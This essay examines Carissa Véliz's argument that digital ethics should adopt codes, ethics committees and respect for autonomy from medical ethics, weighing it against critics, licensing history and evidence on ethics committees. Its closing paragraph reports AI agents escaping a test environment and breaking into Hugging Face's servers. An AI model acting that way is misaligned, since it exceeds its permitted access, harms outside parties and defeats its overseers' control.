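# Carissa Véliz on what digital ethics can learn from medical ethics

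## The 2019 article and its comparison with medicine

Carissa Véliz's *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* (2019) is a three-page comment in the journal *Nature Electronics*. Digital ethics is the study of right and wrong in the design, sale and use of digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). Medical ethics, an older branch of practical ethics, deals with treating patients and doing research on people. Véliz argued that digital ethics should copy three things from medical ethics: codes of ethics, ethics committees and respect for personal autonomy, by which she means the capacity to choose one's own values and live by them. To help enforce these, she proposed licences for computing professionals and a duty of loyalty from technology companies to their users.

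Véliz is a philosopher who wrote her Oxford doctorate on privacy. When the article came out in August 2019, she worked at the university's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and its Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities. She is now an associate professor at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The institute's profile, *Dr Carissa Véliz*, lists her later books: *Privacy Is Power* (2020), the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, which she edited, and *Prophecy* (2026), on prediction and power. She has advised the British and Spanish governments.

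### What prompted it

By 2019 journalists called the public's turn against the large technology companies the "techlash". Véliz attributed it to a decade of data misuse, hacks and corporate wrongdoing. Summarizing her article *Three things digital ethics can learn from medical ethics* for a Springer Nature website, she singled out the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

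Companies had responded with ethics initiatives, and some had gone badly. Google dissolved an AI ethics board in April 2019, about a week after forming it. Critics complained that companies were treating ethics mostly as a selling point. This is usually called ethics washing, meaning talk of ethics that improves a company's image or delays regulation without changing what the company does.

Véliz took the failures largely as a sign of inexperience. The field was new, and most of the people behind these efforts were engineers, lawyers, journalists or businesspeople with little or no background in ethics. Four years later, an episode of the podcast Philosophy Bites (2023) with Véliz still introduced digital ethics as a new field. The critics' diagnosis calls for a different remedy, because training and advice help people who do not know better but do little to change a company that profits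 from carrying on as before.

### The medical history

Hippocrates urged physicians to do no harm. According to Véliz, for most of history physicians had to work out for themselves what that meant, without ethics training or an institution to turn to. She says medical ethics fully developed in the 1970s because of scandals and new technology.

Véliz's example of a medical scandal is the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began to follow 600 Black men, 399 of them with syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease. The researchers told the men that they were being treated for "bad blood" and did not obtain their informed consent, according to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* from the CDC, the US public health agency. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers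 never offered it to the men.

The study lasted until 1972, when Jean Heller of the Associated Press (AP) broke the story using documents leaked by a whistleblower, Peter Buxtun. Véliz credits *The New York Times*, which printed Heller's report on 26 July, but the AP's *50th anniversary* (2022) dates the agency's release to the day before. An official panel judged the study "ethically unjustified" and the government ended it that November. A lawsuit on behalf of the men and their families led to a $10 million settlement in 1974.

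The technology is the mechanical ventilator. Without one, the heart and the brain fail together, because the brain dies without blood, and breathing and circulation stop without signals from the brain. *Defining Death Anew* describes how ventilation broke that link in the 1960s and left hospitals with patients whose hearts beat but whose brains had little or no hope of recovery. It was unclear whether these patients were dead and whether surgeons could take their organs. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School set out "to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death", and *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* recounts how disputes over the idea began almost immediately. A doctor can establish that a brain has stopped working, but whether the person has died also depends on what one means by death, which medical training does not settle.

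Véliz wants the digital world to have its own equivalents of four documents that came out of medicine's troubles:

- The Nuremberg Code (1947) lists ten conditions for permissible experiments on people. It comes from the verdict in the trial of 23 defendants, most of them doctors, over experiments on concentration camp prisoners.
- The Declaration of Geneva (1948) is the World Medical Association's successor to the Hippocratic Oath. The association added respect for the patient's autonomy only in 2017, a change that the American Medical Association covered in the AMA's *Global physician ethics pledge gets biggest makeover in decades*.
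- The Declaration of Helsinki sets out principles for medical research. The World Medical Association, or WMA (1964), adopted it in June of that year and last amended it in October 2024.
- The Belmont Report (1978), the work of a US national commission, names three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good) and justice. They remain the basis of the federal rules on such research, according to HHS, the US health department.

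Véliz stresses that such documents shaped policy around the world without being legally binding. This is correct for the Nuremberg Code, which, as *Evolution of informed consent in research* notes, no nation has ever officially adopted as law. But codes have a weaker record than she allows. Germany had an official circular on human experiments before the war, and the atrocities still followed, as *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* recounts. The Tuskegee study continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code and eight years after the Declaration of Helsinki.

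Expert criticism also achieved little by itself. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher raised concerns about research ethics in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but no immediate action followed, according to *What's the Use?*, a history of US bioethics commissions. In the late 1960s Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a government body to deal with new technologies from the life sciences. The heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg warned Congress that moralisers would use such a body to obstruct science, and the House of Representatives never took up Mondale's idea. The first US bioethics commission came only in response to Tuskegee. That commission wrote the Belmont Report. In the American case, at least, the principles became binding because the state put them into regulations.

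Véliz's two causes also leave out political pressure. *Enhancing the African bioethics initiative* traces modern bioethics to research scandals, medical technology and the civil rights movement. In a talk at Oxford in November 2019, Véliz herself described how the Vietnam War, feminism and arguments over abortion and discrimination drew philosophers into practical ethics. If organised political pressure helped change medicine, scandals and new inventions may not be enough to change the technology industry. The timing also varies by country. *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK* starts its account in the 1980s, so the 1970s date applies mainly to the United States.

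### The argument in steps

Véliz does not number her premises, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Scandal and new technology left medicine with ethical problems that doctors could not solve alone, because their expertise is in keeping people healthy.
2. Digital technology is now in a similar position.
3. Codes of ethics, ethics committees and respect for autonomy were vital to the success of medical ethics in dealing with those problems.
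4. So digital ethics should adopt all three.

For the second premise, she compares Hippocrates with Google, one of the founding companies of the digital age, and its old motto "Don't be evil". Almost nobody thinks of themselves as evil, so the motto doesn't help an engineer notice a problem, let alone solve one. In her Oxford talk, Véliz gave good examples of the same blindness in medicine. Before bioethics, doctors kept diagnoses from patients, randomly assigned people to a treatment or a placebo without telling them they were in a study, and performed rectal examinations on unconscious patients. She attributed these practices to doctors not seeing them as problems, rather than to bad intentions. She thinks programmers and data scientists are similarly unaware of problems with personal data or autonomous cars. This part of the analogy seems sound to the extent that ignorance is the trouble.

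The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least support. Codes, committees and respect for autonomy spread as medical ethics matured, but the article does not show that they caused the improvement, or that they would have done so without the backing of courts, regulators and licensing boards. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that these three elements can work in computing despite its differences from medicine.

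She concedes that the digital world is much more political than medicine and more dominated by private forces, so digital ethics "will have to develop its own ethical practices". In her talk Véliz went further and called the failure to regulate the pharmaceutical industry one of the biggest failures of medical ethics. A drug company, for example, can run a hundred experiments, find in 99 of them that the drug does not work, and publish only the other one. She added that industry also carries out much of the research on AI, which makes this a huge challenge for digital ethics. This is awkward for the third premise, because by her own account medical ethics has done badly in the part of medicine that most resembles the technology industry.

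### Mittelstadt's four differences

The most systematic case against relying on the medical example is Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). It is not a reply to Véliz. Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, circulated a preprint in June 2019, two months before her article, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in November. Both spoke at the same event that month. The programme in *Ethics in AI Seminar* (2019), from TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, lists Véliz second and Mittelstadt sixth. Mittelstadt told the audience that earlier speakers had already made the link with medical ethics for him.

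Mittelstadt's subject is principlism, the approach to medical ethics that rests on four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. The principles have no agreed ranking. People have to specify what each one requires in a given situation and balance them where they conflict. He cites a count of at least 84 initiatives that had issued ethical principles for AI, and a review that found many of them converging on principles close to the four in medicine. The European Commission's expert group, for instance, settled on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. He argues that principles have had real influence in medicine because it has four features that AI development lacks.

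One difference is that medicine has a common aim backed by fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally in the interest of someone who depends on you. Doctors and patients may disagree about what health is, but at some level they want the same thing. AI developers work under constant pressure to cut costs and raise profits, and their companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. When courts use AI in sentencing or insurers use it in their business, the developer, the user and the person affected can want different things. AI development has no equivalent of a patient "whose interests are granted initial primacy in ethical decision-making". Without one, ethical decisions become competitive, whereas in medicine they are cooperative.

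Mittelstadt anticipates the objection that hospitals also have budgets and private firms develop many therapies. He calls the similarity superficial, because strict regulation stops medical institutions from sacrificing patients and research participants to profit. Véliz's remarks about the drug industry at the same seminar count against this. If she is right, the gap between the two fields is narrower than he supposes, but only because medicine is worse than its reputation, which is little comfort to her.

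Mittelstadt next points to professional history. The medical profession has debated for centuries what makes a good doctor, and it has revised its standards after failures. AI developers come from many disciplines with different cultures and obligations, and their professional associations' codes are short and abstract by comparison. Mittelstadt doubts that better drafting alone would fix this. Doctors often see the effect of a decision soon afterwards, but the people who design and train an AI system may never learn what it did to anyone. When something goes wrong, they can rarely trace it to a single person or choice. This makes it hard to say what a good developer would have done.

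Medicine also has methods for turning principles into practice. Ethics committees, professional boards and accreditation schemes work through hard cases and set precedents, so doctors seldom need to reason from principles alone. AI developers have no comparably tested way to turn a principle like "fairness" into a technical requirement. In his seminar talk, Mittelstadt imagined asking the audience who thought AI systems should treat people fairly. He said nearly everyone would raise a hand, but they might all mean something different by "fairly", and each meaning could be rational and defensible. Because people agree on the word, their disagreement surfaces only when somebody has to build the system. In a company, developers usually settle it privately.

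The remaining difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice, and a medical board can revoke their licence. A programmer who breaches a computing association's code of ethics can at most be expelled from the association, and can go on working.

Mittelstadt still thinks ethics is worth pursuing. He wants binding accountability structures, case studies of real commercial systems, and an ethics of organisations and business models as well as of individuals. He also wants ethics to be treated as a continuing process with no purely technical solution. He recommends licensing developers of high-risk AI, perhaps beginning with systems such as facial recognition for the police.

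### How much of this touches Véliz

Véliz proposes to build much of what Mittelstadt finds missing. She does not defend principles alone and, like him, complains that companies write vague ones and change them at will. Her committees would translate principles into decisions, a professional body could revoke the licences she proposes, and her duty of loyalty would address the lack of fiduciary duties. His demand for an ethics of organisations is more of a problem for her licensing proposal, because a licence disciplines the programmer without changing the business model, but her committees and duty of loyalty apply to companies too.

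Some of the gaps seem possible to close. In *From AI ethics principles to practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) set out a three-step procedure for deriving specific criteria from general principles, using military AI as their case. An independent ethics board with members from several interested groups carries it out. This is the kind of method Mittelstadt found missing, though he asked for one with a proven record in commercial development. A professional history is harder to supply. Medicine added its modern ethics to an existing profession, whose American Medical Association had a code in 1847, while computing would have to create the profession and its ethics at roughly the same time.

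Defenders of principlism in AI ethics also reply that Mittelstadt treats principles as raw material for rules and overlooks their effect on professional culture. Many physicians once believed that "doctor knows best". Making respect for autonomy an explicit principle helped to change that, and a physician who believes in it will try to make sure that a patient understands the options rather than do the minimum that consent rules require. The same could happen among developers who now think first of efficiency and scale. This argument is plausible and supports Véliz's case for codes. But physicians' attitudes changed in a profession that could also punish them, so it is hard to know how much of the change was due to the principle alone. The defenders themselves want enforceable rules alongside principles.

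Véliz's institutions would still leave one difficulty, which is that some digital technologies have no clear equivalent of the patient. She proposes that companies owe a duty of loyalty to their users. On a social network the user is also the person whose data the company holds, so it is clear whom the company should be loyal to. But the user of a sentencing tool is the judge, while the defendant has the most to lose. Véliz adds that "our data should never be used against us", which would cover the defendant, but a tool that scores defendants or insurance applicants will count against some of them whenever it works as intended. Her ethics committees would consider the best interests of all stakeholders, particularly the most vulnerable. That is a sensible instruction, but it requires the committees to weigh rival claims, which is the competitive process Mittelstadt describes.

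Véliz would have a stronger reply if she relied more on research ethics than on the ethics of patient care. A researcher wants knowledge, and a participant's interests can conflict directly with that aim, as they did at Tuskegee. The Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report all address this conflict by limiting what researchers may do to people. These limits do not require researchers and participants to share an aim, provided that someone outside the project can enforce them.

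## Codes of ethics and licences for computing professionals

Véliz's first proposal is that computing needs codes of ethics comparable to the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki. She thinks neither legislation nor companies' published principles can take their place. A company writes its own principles, applies them to its own staff and can rewrite them. A professional code covers the members of an occupation whoever employs them, so a doctor who leaves a hospital for a drug company still has to follow it.

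In 2019 the obvious law to rely on was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Véliz objects that it covers only personal data and gives no help with, for example, programming ethical decisions into an autonomous car. She also thinks laws should be narrow, setting the minimum conduct that a society needs to function, while ethics concerns what kind of society people want to live in. The first objection is now dated because the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers much more than personal data, but the second would hold against any statute. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, add that legislation develops more slowly than technology, so a law may be passed after a bad practice has become customary.

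### Company principles and ethics washing

Google published principles for its AI work in June 2018. Véliz calls such commitments a step in the right direction, but she doubts that a business can be impartial about its own conduct. Companies can word their principles vaguely, skip proper consultation and change the text when they like, sometimes without telling anyone.

Google's later actions supported part of this argument. Its 2018 principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it published a new version without the list, which it could do without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

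Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, argues that such documents make ethics washing easy. Company ethics boards and principles usually carry no authority to veto a project. He cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley which found that showing how seriously a company took ethics could matter more than changing a product. Sets of principles also multiplied quickly. In one group of 36 prominent AI documents that Green cites, two dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. With so many to choose from, a company can go "ethics shopping", which van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, describes as choosing the principles that restrict it least.

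Van Maanen accepts that a company's misuse of ethics does not discredit ethics. But he thinks companies have found ethics so easy to misuse partly because academics have also concentrated on drawing up principles. If he is right, a better list of principles from better authors may not help much, and Véliz's proposal depends heavily on finding them.

### Who should write the code

Véliz wants the principles to come from the deliberations of an independent, neutral and diverse body whose main concern is the public interest. She judges two European attempts by this standard.

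In 2016 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, announced an ethics advisory group. Véliz was hopeful about the group and wrote about it that January in *The Guardian* with Julia Powles. The group's 2018 report, which she calls a missed opportunity, was a series of reflections on "socio-cultural shifts" and avoided defining right and wrong in the digital world.

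Véliz rates the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019 as more successful, though she repeats the complaints of Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the expert group that drafted them. In "Ethics washing made in Europe", Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He said the group had too few professional ethicists and that its many industry representatives had watered down what were supposed to be "red lines". One of the lines Metzinger wanted was a ban on governments scoring their citizens. The AI Act now prohibits social scoring, so on this point legislators went further than the guidelines.

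The closest thing to an international code since then is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. International experts wrote the first draft, and public consultation and negotiations between governments followed, a much more inclusive process than a company's. Like the Declaration of Helsinki, the recommendation is not legally binding. But the declaration began as guidance from an association of doctors to doctors, whereas UNESCO mainly addresses governments and cannot expel anyone from a profession.

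Medicine's experience suggests that agreeing on principles may be the wrong place to start. Van Maanen retells an account by Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who worked on the US commission that produced the Belmont Report. Its members came from very different backgrounds, yet they usually agreed about what to do in a specific kind of case. They began to disagree when they turned to the moral reasoning behind their answers. The kind of body Véliz has in mind might therefore get further by deciding hard cases first and drawing a code from them later.

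Codes written independently of companies may also fall short. Washington and Kuo (2020), in *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?*, compared five corporate codes, including those of Google and Microsoft, with ten from professional and other associations. The only noun phrase common to all 15 was "personal data". Both groups of codes treated consumers as if they were the whole of society. Washington and Kuo argue that putting customers first can give less weight to the interests of vulnerable people, such as defendants whom a risk-scoring tool wrongly assesses. Véliz calls the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, "a good start", and it is among the codes they studied.

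### Penalties and the law behind them

Véliz argues that a code of ethics can be enforced without being legally binding, in reply to the common objection that ethics "does not have teeth". Once a code has enough legitimacy and recognition, professionals can be expected to respect it, and those who breach it may face suspension or expulsion from the profession. A doctor who has a sexual relationship with a patient, for example, can lose their licence. Doctors, lawyers and architects all need a licence to work, and Véliz sees no reason to hold computer scientists and engineers to a lower standard, given their influence over people's lives. Mittelstadt similarly finds it odd to license the professions that serve the public but not the people who build systems to replace those professions' judgement.

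The example of the doctor doesn't quite support Véliz's claim. The profession may write the rule about patients, but a medical licence matters because the law forbids practising without one. Similarly, the American rules on research ethics gained force after Tuskegee from the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions seeking federal research money to set up review boards. In Strümke and colleagues' more accurate account, the profession decides what its code contains, and legislation creates the conditions that make the code effective. Véliz's proposal could still work, but it would need a legislature to act, and technology companies can lobby legislatures.

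In July 2025 the EU tied a code to law in another way, by publishing a code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task). Independent experts drafted it, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, while those that refuse, as Meta did, must satisfy the Act some other way. This gives the code weight. Because it applies to companies, it also avoids a fault that Green finds in much of technology ethics, which is to focus on individual engineers and ignore their employers' business models. However, it doesn't create a licence that an individual engineer could lose, and it gives engineers little protection when a manager asks them to do something wrong.

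### Whether codes change conduct

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran the most direct test of a code's effect on programmers, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. All participants then considered 11 situations, taken from a programmers' forum and an earlier study of business ethics, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

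The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected when a car was being officially inspected and reduced its pollution until the inspection ended. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not have it.

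I would not read this as proof that codes are useless.

The participants reported intentions, which may differ from what they would do at work, and a larger sample might have revealed a small effect. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics. Nobody faced a penalty for ignoring the code. Véliz's argument also depends on a code being well known, but only 39 of the 105 professionals said they had known that the ACM code existed.

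Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would write the software. Students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to write it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that helping developers connect their own decisions with notorious cases might work better than a code of ethics. But the students who knew the story may have differed in other ways, and only one of the professionals mentioned it.

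Research on other workplaces offers more support for enforcement. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) is a meta-analysis of more than 30 years of studies of unethical decisions at work. Mittelstadt cites it as finding that the mere existence of a code has no discernible effect, and that codes reduce misconduct only when organisations build them into their culture and actively enforce them. Schell-Busey's (2009) meta-analysis, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, was more favourable, finding a positive and significant effect for codes and their enforcement. *Good apples in good barrels* cautions that the evidence for enforcement comes from a limited number of studies.

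Overall, the evidence favours Véliz's combination of a code and a penalty over a code alone. But this evidence is indirect, because an employer enforcing its own rules is quite different from a professional body that can end someone's career, perhaps for doing what their employer wanted.

### The choice between job and conscience

Strümke and colleagues offer a stronger argument for licences than Véliz does, though they do not discuss her article. They describe developers who discover that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Correcting the discrimination may reduce the tool's performance. The developers tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them. Strümke and colleagues generalised this example from conversations with developers who approached them at conferences and often asked whether to risk their jobs.

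The authors call this a social dilemma. Society would do best if every developer refused such work, but each has so much to lose by refusing that they go along with it. The employer's threat works because somebody else will do the job. If the law required a licence, every qualified replacement would be bound by the same code and risk the same penalty, so the threat would be much less effective. Companies face a similar dilemma, since one that slows down for ethical reasons may fall behind its rivals. The authors expect this to ease if no company can find developers for unethical work.

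On this account, a licence protects developers as well as threatening them. It could also help when developers already know that something is wrong. Volkswagen engineers had objected to their managers about the emissions software, as McNamara and colleagues note, but did not take their concerns to the authorities. Commercial pressure is common in ordinary software work. In the survey *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 respondents who put release deadlines first said that this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. The groups are small, but their answers fit the argument.

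The protection would depend on how precise the code was. Gogoll and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, argue that existing codes leave too much open to guide software development, and would rather have teams deliberate about ethics themselves. If a code merely required fairness, the developer of the hiring tool could refuse to continue and a replacement could accept the job, each believing they had followed the code. Developers would also have to know what they were building, and Green points out that executives can keep engineers from seeing a project's full scope. Finally, a company could move the work to a country that requires no licence, which is much easier with software than with surgery.

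Strümke and colleagues admit that professional codes may achieve less than they hope, and that medicine's system is not foolproof. But they are right that putting an ethicist on the development team doesn't remove the dilemma, because the ethicist is another employee the company can replace.

### The failed attempt to license software engineers

Computing professionals have already debated licensing. In 1993 the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, another large professional body, began working together to establish software engineering as a profession. Around 1998 the Texas engineering board asked for their help in designing a licensing exam. The ACM's governing council opposed licensing in May 1999, calling it premature and unlikely to solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from the joint committee, according to its magazine, Communications of the ACM.

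The council's main reason was that nobody knew how to test whether a person would write safe software. Programs had no equivalent of a building code, and the public would take a licence as a guarantee the profession could not give. Communications of the ACM's *Not Now, Not Like This* adds that the Texas scheme covered only consultants and left out engineers employed by the companies that made safety-critical systems. Some council members also suspected that engineering bodies wanted the fees and the control. The ACM's advisory panel was divided, and some members hoped that licensing would help the field mature.

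Other complaints were more practical. A licensed software engineer had to qualify as a professional engineer, which meant exams on topics such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Educators writing in Communications of the ACM feared that universities would distort their courses to suit the licence, and that states that required a licence for consulting would shut out most leading researchers.

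The main objection has less force against Véliz's proposal. She wants a licence that a professional can lose for misconduct. Like a medical licence, which doesn't guarantee a cure, it wouldn't require a test that guarantees good software. But the ACM's worry about false assurance still applies, since a company could advertise its licensed developers as it now advertises its principles.

The United States got a national licensing exam for software engineers in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs engineering exams, reported in 2018 that only 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, while the chemical engineering exam had 317. NCEES discontinued the software exam after April 2019, four months before Véliz's article appeared. NSPE (2018), the professional engineers' society, quoted an NCEES official as saying that it is hard to get people to take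 an exam when state boards do not regulate the profession. Programmers have little reason to apply for an optional licence, and losing it would hardly matter to them.

A compulsory licence raises the question of who must hold one. Some people who work on AI already belong to another profession, and others belong to none. Strümke and colleagues quote a description of this problem as "a perfect definitional storm". They would require a licence from everyone who develops medium- or high-risk systems, with national bodies keeping the registers, but they leave others to define "AI professional". Some later proposals avoid the need for a definition by licensing companies or models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to the US Senate in May 2023 that an agency should license the most capable AI systems.

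Regulators could also avoid the problem by licensing only the person who signs off a high-risk system, as structural engineers sign off the design of a building. They would then need to define which systems are high-risk and what signing one off means, which is easier than defining a profession. But everyone else on the project would not get the protection that Strümke and colleagues want for them, and a company could look for a signatory who rarely refuses.

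## Ethics committees and testing before release

Véliz's second proposal is that every technology company should have an ethics committee. The committee would make the decision about a product, and its members would be harder to replace than a single person who signs it off. According to Véliz, almost all hospitals now have an ethics committee, though virtually none did before the 1970s.

The committee would have three roles. It would educate the company's staff and stay informed about the concerns of the outside community. It would turn international guidelines into internal policies. It would advise on individual cases, which anyone could bring, including users, clients, programmers and executives.

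Véliz wants an ethics committee to include at least someone who understands the technology deeply and can explain it, a practical ethicist, a lawyer, a risk expert and a member of the public. She suggests adding sociologists and political scientists, because digital products tend to raise more social and political questions than medical treatments do.

Every project would go to the committee before launch and again afterwards to check for unforeseen problems. The committee could block grossly unethical projects. In less clear-cut cases, managers could ignore its advice, but they would bear more responsibility if things went wrong, as doctors do when they act against a hospital committee's recommendation. Members would keep their jobs whatever they recommended. Higher-level, publicly funded committees would oversee the company committees and take the hardest cases.

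A hypothetical company makes a phone keyboard that estimates from people's typing whether they are becoming depressed. A programmer learns that the sales department plans to sell the estimates to insurers and tells the ethics committee, which blocks the sale. The committee also advises the company to analyse only the typing of people who have agreed to it. The product manager expects few people to agree and launches the keyboard with the analysis switched on for everyone. Six months later, the committee follows up and finds that the keyboard has been sending depression warnings to people with arthritis, who never asked for them. The manager bears more responsibility because the committee gave its advice in writing. Some schools also ask for alerts about their pupils. The committee can't agree on whether to allow this, so it passes the question to the public committee above it.

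### Two medical models

When the keyboard committee advises the manager, it acts like a hospital ethics committee, which helps doctors, patients and families with hard cases but usually leaves the decision to them. Studies on people can't start without approval from a research ethics committee, and the keyboard committee uses a similar power when it blocks the sale to insurers. Véliz takes the three roles from hospitals and the power to block from universities, but she doesn't discuss how well they fit together.

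A research ethics committee is the better model for decisions about product launches, because a company about to release a product is more like a researcher than a doctor at a bedside. The work can usually wait, and the people at risk are not present when the decision is made. But regulators enforce a research committee's refusal, while a company could overrule or abolish a committee it had set up voluntarily.

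Research committees also answer a narrower question than Véliz's. Under US regulations, they should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. Véliz wants her committees to decide "whether a particular technology is worth being developed and deployed", which is largely a question about long-range effects. The medical committees with the power to refuse therefore have little practice in the kind of judgement she wants companies to copy.

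Speed is a more practical difficulty. According to *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017), English research ethics committees meet once a month and consider about six studies in a four-hour meeting. A software company may change its products every day, so it would need a rule for which changes count as a new project.

### How well the medical committees work

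Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues tested ethics consultation in a randomised trial in 2003. The 551 patients were in intensive care at seven US hospitals, and their treatment had led to a conflict over values. The researchers assigned 278 to an ethics consultation and 273 to usual care. Among the patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group had spent nearly three fewer days there, and about one and a half fewer in intensive care. Death rates did not differ between the groups, which eased fears that consultation was a pretext for ending treatment early. *Ethics consultations reduce time and procedures in intensive care* (2004) notes that outcomes for survivors did not change either. Of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives the researchers interviewed, 87% found the consultations helpful.

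A later trial, which Schneiderman co-authored, was less encouraging. *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) studied 384 patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care at one San Francisco hospital. An ethicist joined the care of 174 of them, whether or not anyone had noticed a conflict. Those who died had spent an average of 23 days in hospital, compared with 21 days for those who died without the ethicist's involvement. Costs and satisfaction did not improve either. Only 108 patients died, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

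The two results suggest that an ethicist helps more when people already disagree and want advice than when routinely added to every case. If this carries over to companies, the evidence supports Véliz's consultation role better than her demand that a committee assess every project. However, length of stay is a crude measure of ethics, and a committee that reviews a product before launch may catch problems that no single patient's case would reveal.

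The worry about research ethics committees is whether they refuse the right projects. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same application to 12 UK committees without telling the members that other committees had it too. The proposed trial would compare stopping premature babies' milk feeds during blood transfusions with continuing them, both of which are common practices. Nine committees approved it. Three refused because babies would join the trial unless their parents objected, and these committees did not accept that as valid consent.

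Trace and Kolstoe found similar splits when English committees knowingly reviewed the same applications as an exercise. Of 15 committees that considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine, nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes first, and six gave an unfavourable one. The committees raised 130 themes between them, but only eight came up in more than half of the committees. Unlike in a normal review, the committees could not question the researchers, which may have left some concerns unresolved.

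Some disagreement is reasonable in ethics, but company committees with different employers would probably disagree more than these committees, which share guidance, templates and an overseer, the Health Research Authority. The authority runs such exercises to find inconsistencies and improve its training. Véliz's higher committees could do the same for companies by giving several committees the same product to review. This would also help expose a committee that approved whatever its employer wanted.

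### Google, Stanford and OpenAI

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise on problems such as facial recognition. Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) promised that the council would meet four times that year and that a summary of its discussions would be published, but did not offer it any power to block anything.

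Nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders signed a petition to remove James, according to Common Dreams (2019). Critics objected to her positions on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, and said that the council could not function "in the current environment". Bryson (2019) defended the membership, arguing that the members knew things Google did not and would say exactly what they thought.

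The council had little of what Véliz asks for apart from a varied membership, so its collapse is weak evidence against her design. It does raise the question of who chooses the members, which she leaves out. Véliz wants committees to be diverse and their members to keep their jobs "regardless of their ethical views". At Google, that guarantee would have protected James. If a company can't remove members for their views, employees who object to those views can't get them removed either, so a bad appointment would be hard to undo.

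Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is a more successful example. It covers proposals to one of the university's main funds for AI research. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel from several disciplines responds. Applicants receive no money until they have completed the process. *ESR* (2021) reports on the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all the respondents were willing to go through it again. The survey recorded the researchers' own impressions and did not establish whether the projects did less harm as a result.

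The review's timing probably helps, because a researcher can change a plan more easily before the work starts. AI conferences usually consider ethics after a paper is finished. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) recounts that NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others on conditions. A company could copy Stanford by withholding a project's budget until its committee has reviewed the plan. But a company may lose a profitable product when a project changes, while Stanford's fund loses little.

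The dispute at OpenAI bears on Véliz's demand for guaranteed jobs. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of an incident, disclosed in July, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

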